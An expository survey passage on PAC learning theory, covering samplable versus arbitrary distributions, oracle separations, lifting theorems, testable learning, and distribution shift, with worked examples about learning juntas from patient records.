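Earlier work had separated the two models relative to an oracle. In *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, Xiao (2010) studied learners that see unlabelled draws from an unknown samplable distribution and have to build a circuit that generates similar ones. He proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm can do this, then polynomial-time PAC learning is possible under every samplable distribution. He then constructed an oracle relative to which this kind of learning is easy, but some efficiently computable functions are hard to learn under an unsamplable distribution. He did this to show that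 extending his theorem to all distributions would need proof techniques that fail relative to some oracles.

Blanc and colleagues point out that one-way functions do not exist relative to Xiao's oracle. Most researchers expect them to exist in reality, so a separation relative to this oracle is weak evidence about ordinary computers. A separation relative to a random oracle is better evidence, because nobody designed the oracle to produce it, although results relative to oracles do not always hold in the real world.

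Hirahara and Nanashima (2021), in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, found a similar divide under a different assumption, that NP is easy on average, meaning that polynomial-time algorithms solve most instances of NP problems drawn from samplable distributions. Under this assumption, polynomial-size circuits are learnable under every samplable distribution, even in the agnostic setting.

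Their learner tests whether labels are random by estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints the inputs, and then of the shortest one that prints the inputs with their labels. Coin-toss labels add about one bit each, while labels that a small circuit predicts better than chance add noticeably less. As Vadhan showed for the realizable case, an algorithm that tells true labels from coin tosses can be turned into a learner. The test may fail under an unsamplable distribution, because the extra running time allowed for printing the labels may also make the inputs much easier to compress. In line with this, Hirahara and Nanashima construct an oracle relative to which NP is easy on average, but learning stays hard under uniform distributions over some large sets of inputs.

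### Whether the adversary should be unbounded

Standard PAC learning lets an adversary with unlimited computing power choose the distribution, while the learner has only polynomial time. Blanc and colleagues argue that this is too strict. If no polynomial-size circuit can sample from a distribution, collecting the data is already infeasible, and the learner's speed hardly matters. They quote Russell Impagliazzo's remark that real life is presumably "not so adversarial that it would solve intractable problems". Xiao defends restricting the distributions to those that can be sampled efficiently by appealing to the strong Church–Turing thesis, which holds that efficient computation can simulate every physical process. If so, every distribution that occurs in nature can be sampled efficiently.

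The worst case in online learning may also be infeasible to find. Littlestone's dimension is the worst-case number of mistakes when Nature always picks the most damaging next input. Manurangsi and Rubinstein observe that if Nature could make those choices efficiently, the dimension of a class given as a table could also be computed efficiently, which they proved impossible under randomized ETH. They suggest that the model may be too pessimistic. Manurangsi's planted clique result also covers this dimension, and Blanc and colleagues extend their separations to online learning.

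There are good reasons to keep the unbounded adversary, though. A distribution is samplable if a polynomial-size sampler exists, but the polynomial may be large. The process that produces a patient's record includes the patient's body and everything that has happened to it. If simulating that process took 10³⁰ gates, a guarantee that needs more examples than the sampler has gates would be useless, even though the distribution is samplable. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner also needs an upper bound on the sampler's complexity to know how many examples to draw, and a hospital has no obvious way to obtain one.

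The Church–Turing argument is also open to doubt. Quantum devices can probably sample from distributions that no small ordinary circuit can, so the physical version of the assumption would have to allow quantum samplers. People also run searches that take enormous amounts of computation. For example, Bitcoin miners look for inputs whose hashes begin with many zeros, and no small circuit is likely to produce new ones. But the whole network finds only about 144 a day, so a learner could easily memorize them.

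A learner that achieves the standard guarantee needs no extra examples to cover every distribution. For example, the elimination algorithm for conjunctions needs no more examples when the distribution has no small sampler. Whether the model allows all distributions or only those with small samplers matters mainly for interpreting lower bounds.

Most of the lower bounds for specific classes still hold when the adversary must choose a samplable distribution. The hard distribution for conjunctions has a tiny sampler, and so do random RSA and LWE ciphertexts, since anyone with the public key can produce them. Boolean formulas and (log N)-juntas therefore remain hard to learn in samplable PAC under the same assumptions. A circuit can store the fixed-length list of examples that encode a graph, so proper learning of 3-term DNF formulas also remains hard unless RP = NP.

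The random K-SAT proof that DNF formulas are hard to learn does not carry over as directly to samplable PAC. Its list of examples has to be ten times as long as the learner's sample, and a circuit that stores the list is even larger. In samplable PAC, the learner may draw more examples than the sampler has gates, which would be enough to memorize the entire list. So even if its assumption is true, the K-SAT proof does not show that DNF formulas are hard to learn in samplable PAC.

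## What to assume about the distribution

A learner that must work under only some distributions may need fewer examples or less time than one that must work under all of them, but it has no guarantee if the assumption about the distribution is false. The usual assumptions, from strongest to weakest, are that the designer knows the distribution, that it belongs to a structured family, that a small circuit can sample from it, and that it could be any distribution.

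The harm from a false assumption about the distribution depends on whether the problem is realizable. If it is, a hypothesis with error above 5% will misclassify at least one of 93 fresh examples with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution. In the agnostic case, a fresh sample measures the hypothesis's error but doesn't show whether a better hypothesis exists. If a hypothesis is wrong about 20% of new patients, the disease may be hard to predict from the records, or the learner may have missed a rule that is wrong about only 5%.

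### One known distribution

A learner that knows D can calculate how often any two candidates disagree before it sees a single label. An ε/2-cover is a list of functions such that every member of the class disagrees with some function on the list on at most ε/2 of the inputs, weighted by D. Benedek and Itai proved in 1991 that a learner can search this list instead of the class. If the list has N functions, the version of their bound in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks* (2010) is

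m = (32/ε) ln(N/δ).

Some function on the list has error at most ε/2, so it makes about εm/2 mistakes or fewer on the sample. A function with error above ε makes more than εm mistakes on average. The probability that it makes fewer mistakes than the good function shrinks exponentially with εm, and a union bound over the list gives the result.

For example, let the class be the conjunctions on a million variables, with all inputs equally likely. An AND of six literals is true on 1/64 of the inputs, or 1.6%, so at ε = 0.05 every conjunction with six or more literals is within ε/2 of the constant 0. The cover needs only the constant 0 and the conjunctions with at most five literals, about 2.7 × 10²⁹ functions. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 46,000 examples. Under the worst distribution, every learner needs at least 625,000.

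The VC dimension can even be infinite when learning is easy. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the class contain the whole interval and every finite set of points. This class shatters every finite set of inputs, but each finite set has probability zero, so the two constant functions form a cover, and one example is enough to choose between them. Training error over the full class can be misleading, because if the target labels everything 1, the set of points in the sample fits every example but is wrong almost everywhere. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) notes that a class is learnable under a fixed distribution exactly when it has a finite cover at every ε, whether or not training error and true error agree across the class.

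A learner may benefit from a favourable distribution without being told what the distribution is. With the million variables, 800 uniform examples are enough for the elimination algorithm. If the target has five or more literals, the algorithm's answer is wrong only on positive inputs, which are at most about 3.1% of all inputs. If the target has four or fewer, at least one example in 16 is positive on average, and each positive example deletes each wrong literal with probability at least 1/2. Twenty-nine positive examples almost certainly delete them all.

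How much it helps to know the distribution depends on the class. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, study the class of functions that return a single bit of an n-bit input. In their distributions, one bit is a fair coin and every other bit is rarely 1, say 1% of the time. A learner that knows which bit is fair can cover the class with two functions, that bit and any one of the others, because the others nearly always agree. The number of examples it needs therefore does not depend on n. A learner that doesn't know which bit is fair sees many bits that match the labels by chance, and it needs a number of labelled examples proportional to log n. For the class of all functions, knowing the distribution does not help.

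### What the uniform distribution makes faster

DNF formulas are easier to learn when all inputs are equally likely, because long terms are then almost never true. In a formula with 100 terms, deleting every term with 14 or more literals changes the label of at most about 0.6% of inputs. So the learner can restrict its search to short terms. For a formula with s terms over n variables and an allowed error of ε, there are n^(O(log(s/ε))) short terms. This approach fails under an arbitrary distribution, because a long term could be true for most inputs.

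Verbeurgt (1990) gave a quasi-polynomial time algorithm for learning polynomial-size DNF formulas under the uniform distribution, according to *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023). A learner that can also choose inputs and ask for their labels needs only polynomial time. The fastest known distribution-free algorithm takes time n^(O(n^(1/3) log s)) for formulas of size s over n variables. Ignoring constants, its exponent is larger than that of Verbeurgt's algorithm by a factor of about n^(1/3), which is 10 for 1,000 variables and 100 for a million.

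Noise can make learning hard even under the uniform distribution. Suppose the target is a parity function on 100 variables and a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The correct parity agrees with 75% of the labels and every other parity with about 50%, so about 2,400 examples are enough to identify it by checking all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Gaussian elimination fails here, as it does for LWE, because the sum of ten equations is correct only 50.05% of the time. Learning parities of k variables, which are also k-juntas, is usually assumed to take time n^(Ω(k)).

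Even without noise, the best known algorithms for learning k-juntas under the uniform distribution take about n^(0.6k) steps. Pseudorandom functions also remain hard to learn, and learning from few examples remains hard for the uniform version of the class built from satisfiability.

The assumption is very strong because it requires every bit of a patient's record to be an independent fair coin toss. In real records, fever and a raised pulse tend to occur together, and most diagnoses are rare.

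### From simple distributions to mixtures

A structured family of distributions allows some dependence between variables. Suppose two bits record whether a patient is a child and which of two hospitals the patient attended. These bits define four groups of different sizes, and within each group the other bits are independent fair coin flips. The overall distribution is a mixture of four uniform distributions but is not itself uniform.

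A distribution has a depth-d decomposition if a decision tree that tests at most d bits of each input divides the inputs into groups, and the distribution within each group belongs to a simple family. If the simple family is the uniform distributions, depth 0 allows only the uniform distribution, and depth n allows every distribution. A lifting theorem converts a learner for the simple family, called the base learner, into a learner for distributions that have such a decomposition.

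The algorithm in the 2023 theorem first finds the tree and then runs the base learner in each group. It finds the tree by estimating each bit's influence, which measures how much the probability of an input changes when that bit is chosen again at random. This generally requires conditional samples, which are random draws from whatever group the learner specifies. A PAC learner cannot request these samples. For example, it cannot ask for a random patient with a particular rare combination of symptoms.

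Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, prove that learning the decomposition from a feasible number of random examples is impossible. Their algorithm avoids this step:

1. Draw a training set and a separate test set.
2. For every way of fixing d of the n bits, run the base learner on the training examples that match.
3. Among all depth-d trees with these hypotheses at their leaves, return the one with the fewest mistakes on the test set.

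With 100 bits and d = 2, the second step takes 19,800 runs of the base learner. The third step can build the best tree recursively instead of listing all the trees, because once the top bit is fixed, the best tree consists of the best subtree on each side. At d = 5 there are more than 10⁶¹ trees, but the recursion makes about 3 × 10¹¹ calls.

The true tree is among the candidates, and the base learner's guarantee holds in each of its groups, so some candidate has a small error. The chosen tree may divide the inputs differently and run the base learner on data for which it has no guarantee. This does no harm, because the test set measures the error of the complete hypothesis directly.

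If the base learner needs m examples, the lifted learner needs on the order of

2^d · m/ε + 2^d · log n/ε².

Groups with probability below ε/2^d can be ignored, because together they contribute at most ε to the error. Every larger group receives at least about m examples once the training set has 2^d · m/ε. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, depth 2 requires 80,000 examples, and each further level doubles that number. The running time grows faster, as n^(O(d)). On 100 bits, the number of runs rises from 19,800 at depth 2 to 2.4 billion at depth 5.

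The 2025 theorem also works for simple families of distributions other than the uniform ones, provided that fixing some bits of a member always gives another member. For example, the bits may be independent but biased. The earlier method could not handle this case because most such distributions break into uniform pieces only at depth n. The new method also preserves the base learner's tolerance of noise.

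If d is too small, the error on the test set will usually stay high. A designer who doesn't know d can start at 0 and increase it until the error is acceptable or the computation becomes impractical. This is safe in the realizable case, but with noisy labels a high error may mean that no candidate does better.

There is no general rule for which families of distributions make learning possible. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable over a family exactly when, for each ε, one bound on the size of its ε-covers holds for every distribution in the family. Dudley, Kulkarni, Richardson and Zeitouni disproved this with a class that meets the condition but is not learnable. *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that no notion of dimension can determine the number of examples needed for every family, as the VC dimension does for distribution-free learning.

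### Any samplable distribution, or any distribution at all

A much weaker assumption is only that some polynomial-size circuit can sample from the distribution. It helps greatly with the classes built from evasive sets, but the guarantee is useless if the smallest sampler is huge. Nobody can tell from the data how large the smallest sampler is, so the failure would show up only as continued mistakes on new inputs.

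A PAC guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution can fail only if the examples are not independent or if training and test inputs come from different distributions. But many classes have no known fast learning algorithm that works for every distribution.

### Learners that check their own assumption

A designer could first test whether the data fit the assumption and then run the learner that relies on it. Testing for uniformity in full is infeasible because it takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples for n-bit records, or about 10¹⁵ for 100-bit records (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*). A distribution that is uniform over a random half of all possible records looks just like the uniform one until some records in the sample repeat.

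Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, propose a weaker requirement, now called testable learning. The learner may refuse to answer, subject to two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

- If the inputs really have the assumed distribution, the learner answers.
- Under every distribution, if the learner answers, its error is at most ε above that of the best candidate.

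The learner can thus accept data from the wrong distribution as long as its answer is still good, so it only has to test the properties on which its guarantee depends. Suppose these are the probabilities of events involving at most three bits. The agnostic bound for 3-juntas gives 18,270 examples, which are enough to estimate all these probabilities to within 2.5 percentage points. Data in which every record has an even number of 1s, but any 99 bits are independent fair coins, would pass the test. Half of all possible records would never occur, but this would not affect a learner that relies only on groups of three bits.

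Rubinfeld and Vasilyan apply this idea to agnostic learning of halfspaces. Under the uniform distribution, every halfspace has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it well, so a learner can fit a polynomial to the labels and use it to predict. They prove that the approximation remains good whenever the averages of products of a few bits are close to their values under the uniform distribution. The tester estimates these averages, and there are about 4.1 million of them for products of up to four out of 100 bits.

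Their running time was n^(Õ(1/ε⁴)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Later work reduced it to n^(Õ(1/ε²)), the same as for the best learner that does not test. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is already 400, so these algorithms are not practical. According to Bun and colleagues, decision trees with s leaves also have testable learners that run in time n^(O(log(s/ε))).

For some classes, testable learning takes far more time than agnostic learning alone. A function is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes its value from 1 to 0. An algorithm can learn these functions agnostically under the uniform distribution in time 2^(Õ(√n)), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that every testable learner needs time 2^(Ω(n)).

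A small example shows why. Suppose we pick a million 100-bit records at random and give each a coin-toss label. A monotone function can fail to fit the labels only if one record has a 1 everywhere that another does. With probability of about two thirds, no such pair exists, and some monotone function fits all the labels. A learner that draws 100 examples uniformly from this list almost never sees a repeat, so its data look like uniformly random records with random labels. It must answer on such data when the distribution really is uniform, so it must also answer here, but its answer will be wrong on about half of the list. The best monotone function makes no mistakes, so the learner has failed. It can detect the problem only by drawing enough examples to see repeats, on the order of a thousand here. The longest list for which this works grows exponentially with the record length n, and so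 does the number of examples needed.

Juntas are also hard to learn testably. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) proves that if learning noisy parities of k variables takes time n^(Ω(k)), so does testable learning of k-juntas under the uniform distribution. This holds even if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses and only needs an error within a constant factor of the best k-junta's. In the realizable case, where some k-junta labels every input correctly, such queries make juntas easy to learn.

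Unlabelled data can sometimes certify a bound on a learner's error before the learner sees any labels. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, give an example with n possible inputs, where the target gives all but at most √n of them the same label. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner that sees one label and always repeats it has an average error of order 1/√n, which is a fraction of a percent for a million inputs. But the rule would be useless if the distribution were concentrated on the exceptions, and ruling that out takes about √n unlabelled draws, or 1,000 in this case. Dughmi and Pour prove that a single learner that isn't told the distribution can come within a constant factor of every error rate that unlabelled data can certify for m examples, if it has about m² examples. In general, a nearly quadratic increase is unavoidable.

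### When training and test inputs differ

The PAC guarantee applies to new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose 2% of the training records come from patients with a rare condition, and a hypothesis is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. Its error is 2% on the training distribution but 40% at a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have the condition. In general, if no input is more than B times as likely in the new setting as in training, the error can grow by a factor of at most B, which is 20 here.

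If the problem is realizable, a learner can sometimes tell without new labels that a prediction is correct. The target is always among the candidates that agree with the whole sample, so if they all give a new patient the same label, that label is correct, whatever distribution the patient came from. For 3-juntas, the exhaustive search already produces the surviving sets of variables and their truth tables. The learner can refuse to label a record if two tables disagree about it or if it falls on an entry that the sample left blank.

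The learner needs a different test when labels are noisy. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) notes that researchers have extended testable learning to distribution shift and to assumptions about noise. It argues that algorithms in general should check their own assumptions.

Training on the test distribution is not always best, even when it is possible. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves this assuming that one-way functions exist. Like Decatur and colleagues, he hides the key of a pseudorandom function in the labels of a few inputs. The key has n bits, and only n of the 2ⁿ inputs reveal one bit each.

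Suppose n = 128 and the test inputs are uniform. A uniform training example is a special input with probability 128/2¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷, so training on the test distribution almost never reveals any of the key, and a polynomial-time learner cannot predict the labels accurately. If the training examples are drawn only from the special inputs, the learner needs about 695 of them on average to recover the whole key, and it can then compute every label.

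The example depends on a few inputs that are much more informative than the rest. Pérez-Guijarro also considers regular classes, where the number of different inputs in the sample determines how much the learner can find out. He proves that if some training distribution is enough to learn such a class for uniform test inputs, uniform training examples are also enough. Most classes are probably between these extremes, so a designer who can choose which records to label may do better by including more of the rare but informative ones.

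### Choosing an assumption

| Assumption | Gain | Risk | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, such as uniform | Fewer examples if covers are small; faster learning of DNF formulas | No guarantee under any other distribution | Wrong frequencies for single bits or small groups of bits |
| Depth-d mixture of simple distributions | Extends fast learners to some correlated data | Cost rises steeply with d | Error stays high on the test set |
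| Samplable distribution | Exponentially fewer examples for some classes | The sampler may be impractically large | Continuing mistakes on new inputs; no direct test |
| None | Guarantee under every distribution | There may be no fast learner | Does not apply |

Learning the 3-junta on 100 bits requires no assumption about the distribution, because exhaustive search works under any distribution with 443 examples and 72 million look-ups. If the records were uniformly distributed, 165 examples would be enough.

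If each label requires an expensive medical test, the designer can still benefit from a favourable distribution without assuming one. The learner finds a candidate consistent with 165 examples and checks it on 93 new ones. If the candidate gets all 93 right, the designer accepts it after 258 labels. Otherwise, the designer collects more labels, up to the full 443, and searches again. Under any distribution, the chance of accepting a rule with an error above 5%, whether at the check or after the second search, is at most 2% in total. If the labels are noisy, the agnostic search with 18,270 examples is also distribution-free and fast.

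With ten relevant bits out of 1,000, the 15,367 examples are feasible to collect, but exhaustive search would take over a century at 10¹⁸ look-ups a second. If all records were equally likely, the best known algorithm would take about 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants, or one second at that speed. A few dozen patient records would probably be enough to refute that assumption, since many of the bits would almost always be 0.

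If two bits accounted for all the dependence and the other bits were fair, the lifted learner would run the uniform learner about two million times, taking 23 days. With three bits it would take 42 years. Assuming the distribution is samplable would not help, because no fast junta learner is known for that setting either. The designer should test any of these answers on 93 fresh labels before trusting it. This check is reliable only if the labels have no noise.

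For real patients, narrowing the search space is probably more useful than assuming anything about the distribution. If doctors could name 100 variables that include all ten relevant ones, exhaustive search would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ look-ups, which would take a quarter of a second at the same speed. The search would work for any population of patients.
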